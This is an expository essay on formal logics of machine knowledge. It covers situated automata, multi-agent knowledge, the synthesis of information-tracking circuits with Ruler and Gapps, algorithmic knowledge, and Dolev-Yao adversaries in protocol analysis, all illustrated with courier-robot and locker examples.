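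Gates have no memory, so Rosenschein and Kaelbling begin their analysis of digital machines with both gates and delays. They treat each component as an agent and trace the flow of information from one to the next. A delay outputs the value its input had one clock tick earlier. Suppose we attach a delay d to the left sensor, let d start at 0, and now allow people to move parcels. A 1 at d carries the information that the left locker was full one tick ago. It carries the information that the locker is full now only if the background constraints guarantee that nobody can empty a locker within a tick. A 0 at d does not carry the information that the locker was empty one tick ago, because the machine may have only just started, and d starts at 0 whether or not the locker is full.

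### Infinitely many consequences at no cost

Closure under implication made possible-worlds accounts of belief look unrealistic, because no machine could store or derive every consequence of what it believes. The situated-automata approach does not require a machine to do so. A 1 at location a carries the information that the left locker is full, that the left or the right locker is full, that the left locker is full if the right one is, and so on without end. The sensor stores none of these formulas and does no extra work for any of them. Rosenschein and Kaelbling add that the time needed to update a value does not depend on how hard it is to prove anything in the language that describes the value. An analyst might need a long proof to establish what a 0 at the end of a large circuit implies, but the length of that proof does not affect how fast the circuit produces the 0.

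Seel (1991), in *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the viewpoint of an outside observer. Seel's reactive systems respond quickly to a complex environment without consulting a database of formulas. The system and its environment are automata. Each has a public and a private state, and the observer sees only the public ones. The observer also knows some rules about how the automata behave, such as "if this has happened, the environment will do that". At first, many histories are compatible with what the observer sees. The observer then discards every history that conflicts with new events or with the rules.

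If all the remaining histories agree on what the agent will do next, the observer can predict its behaviour. If they disagree, the agent may also lack the information to choose correctly, and an unlucky guess counts as acting in error. If the histories come to agree on the right response in situations where they used to disagree, the observer can say that the agent has learned. Seel reports that these shrinking sets of histories yield a logic with the axioms of S5. The agent satisfies this logic but does not compute with it. An observer may run out of time working through the consequences, but the agent produces its next output without working through them.

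Seel concludes that logical omniscience is not a real problem for such systems. It seems like one only if we read "knows q" as predicting that the agent will answer correctly when asked about q. Seel also notes that the observer's language names only events that matter in the agent's interactions with its environment, so questions about number theory never come up.

That second point does not resolve the case of the courier robot with 3599 in its register, because the robot needs the codes to open lockers. Under the definition, this register and a pair of registers holding 59 and 61 both carry the information that those are the codes, but only the pair would help a robot at the keypad. Closure is harmless here because K(a,p) does not imply anything about what the robot can do with p. For the same reason, ascribing this knowledge to the robot does little to explain its failure.

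Rosenschein and Kaelbling define a *translation* as a function that takes a value at one location and represents its content in another location's code. Turning 3599 into the pair 59 and 61 is a translation. In a machine with finitely many locations and values, every translation is computable, but the number of gates needed may grow exponentially in the worst case. The difficulty of a translation depends on the two codes and cannot be determined from M_a alone.

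Fagin and colleagues stress that this kind of knowledge is a tool for the designer, not for the component. The locker gate, for instance, has no input for asking it whether the right locker is empty. A component that did accept questions would need some procedure for answering them, which the definition does not supply.

### What Alice can know about Bob

For a system with several components, Fagin and colleagues define knowledge in terms of global states, each of which combines the local states of all the components with the state of the environment. A component knows a fact in a global state if the fact is true in every global state of the system in which that component has the same local state. The S5 laws follow as before. But a logic whose laws hold in every system can still omit laws that hold in some of them, so Fagin and colleagues ask whether every pattern of knowledge and ignorance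 that S5 allows can occur.

Their test case involves two robots, Alice and Bob, that observe the weather and then exchange messages in rounds. A message arrives within its round or not at all. The robots send only messages that they know to be true, and they never forget anything. The environment consists of a single fact, whether it is raining in San Francisco. Suppose Alice does not know whether it is raining but does know that one of two things is the case:

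- it is raining, and Bob knows that it is raining; or
- it is dry, and Bob does not know that it is dry.

S5 allows this. The following three global states form a model in which Alice has exactly this knowledge in the first two.

| Global state | Weather | Alice's local state | Bob's local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | A1 | B1 |
| 2 | dry | A1 | B2 |
| 3 | rain | A2 | B2 |

In local state A1, Alice cannot tell global state 1 from global state 2, so she does not know whether it is raining. In global state 1, Bob knows that it is raining, because B1 occurs only with rain. In global state 2, Bob does not know that it is dry, because B2 also occurs with rain.

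Yet Alice and Bob can never get into this position. Suppose it is dry. Then neither robot knows that it is dry. If Bob sent the message "I don't know that it is raining", Alice could rule out the first alternative and conclude that it is dry. But two robots cannot discover the weather just by talking if neither knew anything about it beforehand. So it must be raining. This argument works whenever Alice has the same information, so she knows it is raining, which contradicts the original supposition.

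In the three-state model, rain is compatible with A1 in global state 1 and with B2 in global state 3. If the robots observe the weather independently, rain must also be compatible with A1 and B2 together, but the model has no such global state. Adding it would destroy Alice's knowledge, because she could no longer rule out that it is raining and Bob does not know it. Fagin and colleagues call the requirement that such combinations exist the *pasting condition*.

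They prove that the condition holds in every state of knowledge that can occur in a system that meets three assumptions. The first is that its components never forget. The second is that the environment determines which initial local states are possible, and does so separately for each component. The third is that the environment has no influence after that. Without any one of these assumptions, every state of knowledge that S5 allows can occur in some system that meets the other two. Alice's supposedly impossible state of knowledge arises in each of the following cases.

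Suppose the fact is "the line between us is working" instead of a fact about the weather. The line is working, Alice sends "Hello", and Bob receives it. Bob now knows that the line works. Alice does not, since her message might have been lost. But she does know that either the line works and Bob knows it, or the line is down and Bob does not know it, because Bob cannot distinguish a broken line from Alice sending nothing. The earlier argument fails here because it assumed that Bob could send Alice a reply even if the fact were false, and no reply would arrive over a broken line.

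**The return line is separate and reliable.** Bob's messages to Alice travel over a second line that always works, and the fact in question is that the line from Alice to Bob works. After the same "Hello", Alice is in the same state of knowledge, but this time a reply from Bob would get through. This case violates the assumption that two robots cannot learn something by communicating if neither knew it beforehand. The arrival of "Hello" is evidence that the line works, so Bob learns something that the robots did not know even by combining their knowledge.

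**Bob can forget.** In a variant of the weather example, Alice knows that Bob never forgets that it is raining but may forget that it is dry. It is raining, and Bob knows it. He first sends "I know whether it is raining" and then "I don't know that it is dry". Alice cannot tell whether Bob knows that it is raining or knew that it was dry and has since forgotten. A machine that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory to record every message. Fagin and colleagues suggest that any machine with a finite number of states is a natural example of one that forgets.

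In systems that meet all three assumptions, S5 needs an additional law. If the components' pooled knowledge rules out a complete state of the environment, then at least one component rules it out on its own. The weather has only two states, so Alice and Bob cannot work out the weather by pooling their knowledge unless one of them already knew it. The law is consistent with the locker circuit, where a and c together carry the information that the right locker is empty, although neither does so alone. The right locker is full in two complete states, w1 and w3. The gate's output rules out w1, and the left sensor's bit rules out w3.

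Other assumptions produce other laws. In some distributed programs, the "environment" consists only of the initial values of the components' own variables. If the components also never forget, their pooled knowledge includes every fact that the logic can express. But the laws for what each component knows individually are still just those of S5.

### More constraints, more information

What Alice knows therefore depends both on the contents of Alice's memory and on background constraints, namely whether the line can fail and whether Bob can forget. When an analyst adds a constraint, W loses some worlds, so M_a(v) may lose situations but cannot gain any. The resulting set implies everything the original set did and possibly more. The value v at location a therefore carries at least as much information as before, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

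Suppose the locker staff always fill the left locker before the right one. This rules out w3, in which only the right locker is full. A 0 from the left sensor now carries the information that both lockers are empty, and a 1 from the right sensor carries the information that both are full. A 0 from the gate now establishes that the right locker is empty, whereas before it established only that at least one locker was empty.

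The constraints may also concern the machine's own behaviour. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note that the information in an input signal can depend on how the agent acts. Suppose the robot reads its sensors only after a dispatcher has confirmed that at least one locker is empty. This rules out w1, so a 1 from the left sensor carries the information that the right locker is empty. If a programmer later lets the robot read its sensors without waiting, the same 1 no longer carries that information. Changing the part of a program that controls actions can therefore make another part's assumptions about its inputs false.

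The truth law does not protect against false constraints. Under the law, whatever a location carries is true in every *possible* situation, but a broken sensor or a careless employee can put the real machine in a situation that the analyst excluded. Suppose the analyst has assumed that the left locker is always filled first, but someone fills only the right one. The sensors then output the pair [0,1], which occurs in none of the worlds w1, w2 and w4. M_[a,b]([0,1]) is therefore the empty set, which implies every proposition. By the definition, the pair carries the information that both lockers are full and also that both are empty. The analyst can infer from this that one of the constraints is false, but the definition does not show which one.

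## How can a machine be designed so that its states carry the intended knowledge?

The analysis of the locker circuit started from a finished machine and worked out what information each value carried. An engineer works in the other direction, starting with the information a part should carry and looking for a circuit that makes the part carry it. Rosenschein gave a general solution in *Synthesizing Information-Tracking Automata from Environment Descriptions* (1989), which Rosenschein and Kaelbling reprinted in their 1990 report. The engineer describes the environment and states what each part of the machine should track, and a compiler derives the circuit.

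### Values with intended meanings

Rosenschein gives each location in the machine an *informational data type*, which has three components:

- D, the set of values the location can hold;
- M, a meaning function that assigns a proposition to each value;
- R, a representation function that assigns a value to each proposition.

His example is a register that holds a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. Each value is a pair [b, n], where b is a "valid bit". The pair means that Fred is at least n years old if b is 1, and has no content if b is 0. So M([1,14]) is the set of situations in which Fred is at least 14, and M([0,14]) is the set of all situations.

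Most propositions are not lower bounds on Fred's age, so R usually has to approximate. For "Fred is 16 and lives in Paris", the closest value this register can hold is [1,16]. The register can't represent any of the information in "Fred is under 30", so R returns a pair with valid bit 0. Rosenschein requires every proposition φ to imply M(R(φ)), so storing a proposition can lose information but cannot add any. He also generally assumes that R chooses the most specific value available, so it doesn't return [1,10] when it could return [1,16].

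### The machine that the environment determines

The method also needs two facts about the environment. The first, φ0, is a proposition true at time 0 in every possible world. The second is a function S, which takes a proposition true at one moment and returns a proposition that must be true one clock tick later. For example, if Fred is at least 14 now, he will be at least 14 at the next tick. Both may be weaker than the full truth. Rosenschein argues that the designer can only approximate it, because the possible worlds depend partly on the behavior of a machine that has not been designed yet.

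Let *in* be the machine's input location and *a* its internal location. The initial value of a is

v0 = R_a(φ0)

and if the input is u while a holds v, the next value of a is

f(u,v) = R_a(S(M_in(u) ∩ M_a(v))).

The intersection is all the information that the input and the stored value together give about the world at this moment. S turns it into what must be true one tick later, and R_a stores as much of the result as will fit in a. Suppose Fred's register holds [1,14] and a clerk enters [1,16] from a school record. Together these mean that Fred is at least 16, which will still be true at the next tick, so the register changes to [1,16]. If the clerk had entered [1,12], the register would have stayed at [1,14].

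Here the designer stipulates the meaning of v, and the stipulation could be false. This was not possible in the analysis of the locker circuit, where M_a(v) was defined as the set of situations in which a has the value v. Rosenschein proves by induction on t that the stipulation is true in every possible world w at every time t, provided that the stipulated meanings of the inputs are true.

1. **Time 0.** The proposition φ0 is true at time 0 in w. It implies M_a(R_a(φ0)), by the requirement on R. Since a starts with the value R_a(φ0), the meaning of its value is true at time 0.
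2. **The next tick.** Suppose the meaning of a's value is true at time t. The meaning of the input is also true at t, by assumption, so their intersection is true at t.
3. By the definition of S, applying S to this intersection gives a proposition that is true at t + 1.
4. That proposition implies the meaning of the value that R_a assigns to it, again by the requirement on R. This value is f(u,v), which is what a holds at t + 1. So the meaning of a's value is true at t + 1.

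The proof depends only on this property of R, so a crude representation is as safe as a fine one. But the assumption about inputs has to hold at every tick. If the clerk once types 40 for a boy of 14, no later entry can lower the bound, so the register will keep [1,40] and be wrong for the next 26 years.

### Reasoning at compile time

A compiler cannot work with sets of situations directly, so Rosenschein describes them with formulas. The meaning of Fred's register becomes the formula age(fred, [U1,U2]), where the variables stand for the valid bit and the number. A *background theory*, a list of facts about the environment, replaces φ0 and S. The compiler checks whether one value's meaning implies another's by trying to prove the implication from the background theory.

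The compiler may find several true things to store in the same location, so the designer supplies a rule for combining them. For Fred's register, the rule combines two pairs, [U1,U2] and [V1,V2], into one. The new pair's valid bit is "U1 or V1". Its number is the larger of U2 and V2 if both pairs are valid, and the number from the valid pair if only one is. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, because the rule represents the intersection of two propositions.

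Facts in the background theory can also link one data type to another. If people can vote at 18, the designer can add the fact that whenever Fred's register holds [U1,U2], the bit "U1 and U2 ≥ 18" is a correct value for a location that tracks whether Fred can vote. This gives the compiler part of a translation from ages to voting rights, which a comparison and an AND gate can implement. A 1 in the new location means that Fred can vote, but a 0 must carry no information, because a lower bound of 14 is compatible with Fred being 50. The register's link to Fred is fixed at compile time. If the machine had to learn at run time whether the register concerned Fred or Sam, the register's values would have to encode that as well.

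For each internal location, the compiler then looks for two kinds of theorem. The first kind concerns what is true at time 0, and the compiler can use it to compute the location's initial value. The second kind states that if the present inputs and internal values mean what they should, a certain expression will be a correct value for the location at the next tick. The compiler joins these expressions with the combining rule to produce the description of a circuit.

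Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, quote an example from Kaelbling that shows how little of the designer's reasoning remains in the circuit. The designer states that it is raining whenever input bit 1 is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer wants an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. Suppose that, to use the fact about the sun, the machine also has a second input bit, which is on only when the sun is hidden, and one stored bit, which, like the output bit, is meant to be on only if the ground is wet.

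There are two ways to prove that the ground will be wet at the next tick. Either it is raining now and the sun is hidden, or the stored bit is on and the sun is hidden. The combining rule for a single bit is "or", so the next stored bit should be "hidden and (raining or stored)". In the circuit, an OR gate takes the rain bit and the stored bit, an AND gate combines its output with the sun bit, and a delay feeds the result back as the new stored bit. The designer wanted the OR gate's output, which is on only when the ground is wet now, although the circuit contains no sentence about rain, sun or ground.

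The compiler may take a long time to find the proofs, but the machine never repeats them. At each tick it evaluates a fixed set of expressions. If every operator takes bounded time, the depth of the expressions bounds the time for an update. The designer can also stop the compiler early. If it had found only the first of the two proofs, the circuit would have lost track of the wet ground soon after the rain stopped, but the output bit would still have been on only when the ground was wet. More proofs usually mean more operations at each tick, so Rosenschein suggests letting the compiler count the operations and halt at a limit.

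If the language for describing the environment is unrestricted, proof search is undecidable, so no compiler could always determine whether a given fact follows. Rosenschein therefore restricts designers to *Horn clauses*, rules that draw one conclusion from a list of conditions, as in the programming language Prolog. Rules can mention the initial moment or the next tick, and the compiler abandons any proof that uses more than one next-tick rule. A designer can write "if it is raining, the ground is wet" but not "if the van has left, the parcel is in the left locker or the right one", unless a single predicate stands for the whole disjunction.

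For the courier robot, the construction leaves much of the work to the designer. Suppose the input register holds the number on the label, each value of a second register is a pair of primes, meaning that those primes are the codes, and the codes never change. When the input is 3599, the formula for f gives the pair 59 and 61, so f factors numbers. The formula specifies the function the robot needs but gives no method of computing it. For the compiler to build the circuit, the designer would have to supply either a separate fact for every possible label or both a rule containing an expression for factoring and a circuit that evaluates that expression.

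### Rex, Ruler and Gapps

Three programming tools put these ideas into practice. Rex, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling introduced in their 1986 paper, lets a programmer use Lisp to generate a description of a digital circuit made of gates and delays. The circuit is finite and delivers an output on every cycle, so each cycle takes constant time. But Rex is close to an ordinary programming language, and programmers have to work out for themselves which circuit will carry the information they want.

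Ruler and Gapps, both built on Rex, let the programmer write rules instead. They divide the machine into a perception component, which holds and updates all the memory, and an action component, which turns the memory's current contents into outputs. Ruler compiles the perception component and implements the Horn-clause version of Rosenschein's method. Gapps compiles the action component.

The information a signal carries can depend on how the machine acts, and a designer who builds perception separately from action cannot use such dependencies. Kaelbling and Rosenschein accept this limitation for simplicity when the dependencies are few, and they describe an alternative in which the designer refines both components together, learning more about what each signal carries as the behaviour becomes more definite. They also defend the division against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who favoured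 building one narrow behaviour at a time, each with its own sensing and action. In their view, his method avoids needless generality but tends to produce very specific behaviours rather than parts that a designer can recombine.

### Goals as a kind of information

An action component needs goals as well as information, and Kaelbling and Rosenschein define the first in terms of the second. They assume a single top-level goal, N, for "Nirvana". A location x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N:

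G(x,p) = K(x, p implies N).

A goal in this sense is a condition that would be enough for Nirvana (N). The definition yields the usual rule for adopting subgoals. If x has the goal q and carries the information that p implies q, then by closure under implication x also carries the information that p implies N, so p is a goal too.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein's main example is a hungry agent with a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. One location, a, carries all of this information. A component then maps several values of a to a single value at a second location, b, and that value is compatible with the left drawer containing an apple or not. The agent is still hungry and the sandwich is still in the right drawer, so opening that drawer is still a way to get food. But b does not carry the information that opening the left drawer would also work. Kaelbling and Rosenschein regard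 this as a single event that can be described either as b forgetting about the apple or as b committing to the subgoal of opening the right drawer.

The definition also produces goals that nobody would want to ascribe. A false proposition implies everything, so every location has "2 + 2 = 5" as a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note this and set such trivial goals aside, but the subgoal rule generates others that are less obviously trivial. "Open the right drawer and smash the left one" implies "open the right drawer", so any location with the goal of opening the right drawer also has the goal of opening it and smashing the left one. Nirvana could be defined to require an intact left drawer, but then opening the right drawer would no longer be sufficient for Nirvana, and the definition would exclude that goal too. Goals in this sense are sufficient conditions, and something else in the design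 has to choose among them.

In Gapps, programmers write rules that reduce goals to simpler ones. The basic types of goal are to perform an action, to achieve a condition, and to maintain a condition. The compiler reduces the top-level goal until only actions are left and produces a list of condition–action pairs. At each tick, the circuit carries out the action paired with the first true condition on the list. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) gives the example of a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are not to crash, to get a block into room 3, and not to bother people. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without hitting a wall, so the circuit drops the lowest-priority goal and the robot asks somebody to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. The circuit doesn't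 reason about priorities while the robot runs, because the compiler has already turned them into an order of conditions.

Goals can conflict in ways the compiler does not resolve. If a robot has one set of rules for fetching a hammer and another for fetching a saw, and the tools are in different rooms, no action satisfies both sets. The programmer has to add a rule for pursuing both goals, such as fetching the nearer tool first and holding on to it while fetching the other.

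Kaelbling reports a proof that Gapps programs are correct, but it guarantees less than Rosenschein's proof does for perception. It shows that whenever a condition in the program is true, the associated action "leads to" the goal. For a goal of achievement, this requires only that the action not rule out eventually achieving the goal. A robot that stands still forever meets this requirement as long as success remains possible. Kaelbling wanted to require actual progress but found no good way to define it for every domain, and left programmers free to adopt a stricter definition for their own. The proof also allows situations for which the program has no action, in which case the circuit outputs an error signal.

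### Planning as perception

Classical planning programs search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein fit such a program into their framework by placing it in the perception component. In their example, a register in the planner carries the information that moving forward, turning left and moving forward again will bring the robot into the mail room. While the search is running, the register holds a value that means "no answer yet". If the robot has a plan, it carries out the first step. If it has no plan, it drives towards the room when time is short and waits when there is plenty of time.

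The planner makes explicit what the machine already knew implicitly. If the route follows from the robot's map and position, then as soon as the robot has both, its state as a whole carries the information that the route will work. The register carries that information only several ticks later, and the action component can't use it until then. The world may have changed by that time, so the planner has to monitor the conditions its plan depends on and start again if one fails. In the worst case, the planner never produces a plan and the robot only reacts.

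*Integrating Planning and Reactive Control* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1989) argues that the difference between planned and reactive behaviour depends largely on how an observer describes the system. A system that seems to compute plans can be redescribed as a set of responses to situations, and the reverse. Marcel Schoppers had arrived at a related idea, the *universal plan*, which assigns an action to every situation a robot might meet. In *Moving Walls* (2008), Schoppers traces the idea to failures of a robot called Flakey, whose program assumed a doorway where there was none and treated a wall as a movable obstacle. Schoppers concluded that the program worked well only where it used sensor feedback, and that elsewhere its built-in expectations overrode the sensors.

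Kaelbling at first considered universal plans too large for practical use. Two years later, Kaelbling and Rosenschein showed that one general rule lets the Gapps compiler construct them by searching backwards from the goal, up to a depth the programmer sets. They tested this in a world of three blocks, where the goal was to have block a on b and b on c before time 2. Gapps produced five condition–action pairs, which do not cover every arrangement of the blocks because some need more than two moves. For larger worlds, where searching every situation in advance is impractical, Kaelbling and Rosenschein recommend a planner that runs alongside the circuit.

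### Why probabilities do not combine in the same way

Constructing f requires intersecting the information carried by the input with the information carried by the stored value. This step fails when the information is only probable, as it usually is with real sensors. Suppose two light beams cross a locker, one above the other. An ordinary parcel blocks exactly one beam, while a badly hung door blocks both when the locker is empty. Of 19 equally likely cases in which at least one beam is blocked, nine have a parcel in the upper beam, nine have one in the lower beam, and one has the bad door.

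| Reading | Cases | Cases with a full locker | Probability that the locker is full |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper beam blocked | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| lower beam blocked | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| both beams blocked | 1 | 0 | 0% |

With a different set of cases, the two figures could both still be 90% while the combined probability was 100%. So a designer who builds one subsystem around each beam can't determine the combined probability from the two separate figures.

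Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a version of the theory for uncertain correlations, using what they call *stable probabilities*. The designer asserts bounds on the probability of a proposition given partial information about the machine's state. A prototype tool written in Prolog then derives circuits from these assertions piece by piece, as Ruler does from facts that are certain. The designer can again build a machine from parts, but has to know more. A bound is useful for combining parts only if it still holds when information from the other parts is added. The 90% for the upper beam does not hold once a signal shows that the lower beam is blocked too.

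### What ran on robots, and what remained unfinished

Programmers at SRI International, a research institute in California, used Rex to program its mobile robot, which updated its internal state many times per second. Kaelbling reports that Gapps was also very useful there for writing navigation programs, partly because the programmer could test each behaviour separately. In *Integrating Reaction Plans and Layered Competences Through Synchronous Control*, Bonasso (1991) describes experiments in which two land robots and one undersea robot, using an extended version of Gapps and Rex, carried out their tasks robustly during normal changes in their surroundings.

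These robots are evidence that the circuit language and the compiler of actions work. Rosenschein tested Ruler, the tool that derives what a machine knows from a description of its environment, on a much smaller scale, using several small examples of tracking and grouping objects. Ruler's compiler handled these, but he found that some Ruler programs could make the search unacceptably large, and he wanted tools for detecting circular and redundant proofs.

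Vision would have been a harder test of the theory. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's group used the theory to analyse several existing model-based vision algorithms, including Goad's and Grimson's, which match features of an object model to features of an image. The analysis clarified the logic of these algorithms, but it did not suggest how to extend them to less restricted scenes or how to compile a description of such scenes into a circuit that recognises objects. The group also designed a large robotic demonstration and had implemented much but not all of it when the project ended in 1990. The project also produced learning algorithms, which Kaelbling demonstrated on a small mobile robot. They were meant to let a machine correct errors in its specification by trial and error, but Rosenschein's proof does not cover these algorithms.

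Wooldridge and Jennings thought that the approach appeared to combine the best elements of reactive and symbolic systems, but that its theoretical limits were not well understood. They pointed out that it resembled the automatic synthesis of programs from specifications in temporal logic, the logic of statements about time, which was itself a difficult and unfinished field. Rosenschein had already acknowledged the similarity in 1989, but said that the earlier work on temporal logic did not connect its specifications to an account of what the machine's states carry. This difference changes what a specification is about, but it does not make proofs easier to find. The restriction to Horn clauses does make proofs easier to find, and the evidence that designers can still express what they need is Ruler's few small examples.

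A compiled machine also can't apply a rule that it learns later, because all its inference is finished before it starts. Kaelbling and Rosenschein address this in the action component by interpreting the goal-reduction rules while the machine runs. A fixed circuit can do this if the rules are known in advance and none of them refers back to itself, and the circuit's depth equals the length of the longest chain of rules. A machine that acquires new rules as it runs needs general-purpose machinery for applying them, and it can guarantee its response time only by limiting how many it applies at each tick.

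## How is the knowledge that a machine can compute defined?

A machine may not derive a conclusion by the time it needs it, and the definitions given so far don't account for this. A courier robot with 3599 in its register implicitly knows the codes before it has done any division. If its stored sentences and rules would eventually yield the codes, it also believes them in Konolige's sense, however long the derivation takes. In 1994, Halpern and colleagues proposed a definition they called *algorithmic knowledge*, in which a machine explicitly knows a fact when the procedure it actually runs answers "Yes" to a question about that fact.

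### An algorithm inside the state

In their framework, a machine's local state is a pair (A, ℓ). A is the machine's *local algorithm*, and ℓ is its *local data*, meaning everything else in the state. Given a sentence φ and the data, the algorithm must halt with "Yes", "No" or "?". Explicit knowledge, written X, is then defined by

Xφ is true exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

Kφ, for implicit knowledge, keeps its earlier meaning: φ is true in every possible situation with the same local state.

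The answer "No" means that the machine does not know φ, not that φ is false. Suppose the robot has factored 3599 and receives the query "the left locker's code is 59". The statement may well be true, but the robot cannot tell from the number on the label which code opens which locker, so the correct answer is "No". The answer "?" means that the algorithm could not work out whether the machine knows φ.

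Halpern and colleagues include the algorithm in the machine's state because the existence of a correct algorithm is not enough to show that the machine can compute what it knows. For any single yes-or-no question about what a machine knows, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" is correct, and any computer can run both. Their definition therefore depends on the algorithm that the machine will run in its present state.

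Separating algorithm from data also distinguishes the advantage of having more data from that of having a better algorithm. A novice at blackjack sees the cards on the table and applies a crude rule for drawing another. An expert has more data, because she remembers the cards from earlier rounds, and also has a better rule. The line between data and algorithm is sometimes arbitrary. A decryption key, for instance, can count as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, and Halpern and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst.

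### Ten divisions or seventeen

Suppose the robot's algorithm divides the number on the label by successive primes, reaching 59 on the seventeenth division. If the robot has time for only ten divisions, it stops after trying 29 without finding a factor. It has learned that both codes are greater than 29, but it cannot identify them. It has the same implicit knowledge of the codes as a robot that completes all seventeen divisions.

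The table compares four robots that have the same register but different algorithms. The third looks for two candidate numbers in the query, checks that both are above 1, and multiplies them. This test is reliable because a product of two primes can be factorised into two numbers above 1 in only one way.

| Algorithm | "Both codes are above 30" | "The codes are 59 and 61" | "Both codes are above 50" |
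|---|---|---|---|
| always answers "?" | ? | ? | ? |
| divides by ten primes | Yes | ? | ? |
| multiplies the candidates in the query | ? | Yes | ? |
| divides by seventeen primes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four robots implicitly know all three facts. The definition of algorithmic knowledge has a weakness, though. The robot in the third row has algorithmic knowledge that the codes are 59 and 61, but it could not open a locker because it recognises the codes only when a query supplies them.

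The remedy is to choose queries that don't give the answer away, such as "the smaller code begins with a 5". If a label had 600 digits and each code had 300, ten such questions per digit, or at most 3,000 in all, would be enough to find the smaller code. An algorithm that answered all of them quickly and correctly would therefore be a fast method of factoring. So whether algorithmic knowledge implies an ability to act depends on which sentences the machine is asked about.

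### When a "Yes" can be trusted

The definition of X allows an algorithm to answer "Yes" when φ is false. Halpern and colleagues accept that X alone describes belief, and they add a condition for knowledge. An algorithm is *sound* in a given system if, wherever the machine runs it, it answers "Yes" only when Kφ is true and "No" only when Kφ is false. If the algorithm is sound, Xφ implies Kφ, which in turn implies φ.

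This looks as if a designer would have to check every "Yes" against all the possible situations. In fact it is enough that the algorithm never says "Yes" to a sentence that is false at the time:

1. Suppose the algorithm meets this condition and answers "Yes" to φ in the local state (A, ℓ).
2. In every other possible situation with the same local state, the machine runs the same algorithm on the same data. Unless the algorithm involves chance, it answers "Yes" there too.
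3. By the condition, φ is true in all these situations, which is what Kφ means.

Whether an algorithm is sound depends on the background constraints as well as the arithmetic. A robot that divides perfectly but has an unreliable scanner still has an unsound algorithm, and its "Yes" expresses only a belief.

Soundness is also easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" never makes a mistake. Halpern and colleagues therefore also define an algorithm as *complete* if it always answers "Yes" or "No". When an algorithm is both sound and complete, X and K coincide, and the machine can compute everything it implicitly knows. Few machines could meet that standard for every sentence, so the definition can also be restricted to a chosen set of sentences and a chosen set of data. Dividing by seventeen primes is complete for questions about the pair of codes, provided that the smaller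 code on every label is at most 59.

Algorithmic knowledge has no logical laws of its own, because an algorithm can give any pattern of answers. But the algorithm and its data are both part of the local state, so the state determines the answer, and the system implicitly knows what that answer will be. If Xφ is true, then K(Xφ) is true, and if Xφ is false, then K(not Xφ) is true. Before it starts dividing, the robot with seventeen divisions implicitly knows that it will find the codes, although running the algorithm may be its only way to find out.

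The framework divides time into rounds instead of counting the steps of a computation. The analyst chooses the length of a round, and the framework assumes that every local algorithm finishes within one. A longer computation has to be spread over several states. If a round allows ten divisions, the robot can store the last prime it tried and resume from there in the next round. It then lacks algorithmic knowledge of the codes in the first round but has it in the second, though it has received no new information about the lockers.

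### The same observations as labels and as premises

Because arbitrary algorithms are hard to reason about, Pucella studies only those that look for a derivation in a *deductive system*, a set of rules for inferring new facts from old ones. The rules come from Konolige's model, which does not specify where the initial facts come from. Pucella takes these facts to be the machine's observations, meaning whatever it can determine just by examining its local state.

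A state in this logic is a pair (e, O), where O is the machine's finite set of observations and e is everything else. Both kinds of knowledge depend on O:

- Kφ is true when φ is true in every state with the same O.
- Xφ is true when the machine's rules derive φ from O.

These definitions make Pucella's classification of the two approaches of the 1980s precise. The situated-automata approach, the implicit case, uses the observations in O only to tell states apart, so they could be arbitrary marks, and the machine needs no rules. The approach of interpreted symbolic structures, the explicit case, uses the observations as premises, so their form matters, and what the machine knows depends on its rules. An analyst can apply both definitions to the same machine, so the approaches are less opposed than the debate suggested.

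Pucella's logic keeps the S5 laws for K and adds three axioms, in which Ob(p) means that p is among the observations:

- if Xφ, then K(Xφ);
- if Ob(p), then X(Ob(p));
- if Ob(p), then K(Ob(p)).

Together with ordinary propositional logic, these are sound and complete when nothing is known about the rules. No axiom lets us infer φ from Xφ. Sensors can fail, so the machine may observe p when p is false, and its rules may be bad.

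When the rules are known, each becomes an axiom. For example, a rule that infers t from t1 and t2 becomes "if X(t1) and X(t2), then X(t)". An analyst can then prove what a machine with at least these rules explicitly knows. But the analyst can't use the new axioms to prove that the machine does *not* know something, because a machine with more rules might derive it.

Adding X does not make the logic harder to decide. For one agent, testing whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. For two or more agents, the test is PSPACE-complete, as it is for K alone. These results allow any set of rules. If the analyst fixes the rules, the problem can become arbitrarily hard, because finding derivations may be arbitrarily hard. For one agent, the problem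 remains NP-complete if a short proof can confirm that a derivation exists and each state contains a limited number of observations.

As in Konolige's model, X requires only that a derivation exist, however hard it is to find. Pucella therefore chooses deductive systems for which a fast search exists, such as *local* systems. If a local system can derive a conclusion, it can do so using only expressions that already occur in the premises, the conclusion or the rules. This leaves few enough expressions to search in polynomial time.

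### An eavesdropper without the key

Security protocols are the main application of this work. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, for instance one that lets two computers agree on a secret key, and an analyst has to show that an adversary who intercepts the messages cannot learn the secret. A logically omniscient adversary would be useless for this purpose. The standard alternative dates from 1983, when Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an adversary that can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys it holds, but cannot break the encryption. Pucella writes these abilities as rules:

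- An adversary that receives a message has that message.
- An adversary that has an encrypted message and the matching decryption key has the contents.
- An adversary that has two messages joined together has each of them.

Further rules let it build new messages by joining and encrypting those it has.

Suppose the adversary intercepts a message m encrypted with key 1, and also the decryption key for key 1, itself encrypted with key 2. The rules don't let the adversary derive m from these two items. If it later intercepts the decryption key for key 2, it can decrypt the second item to get the decryption key for key 1, and then read m. In Pucella's model, the adversary implicitly knows from the beginning that it possesses m, because m is inside something it has intercepted, but it knows this explicitly only after the third interception.

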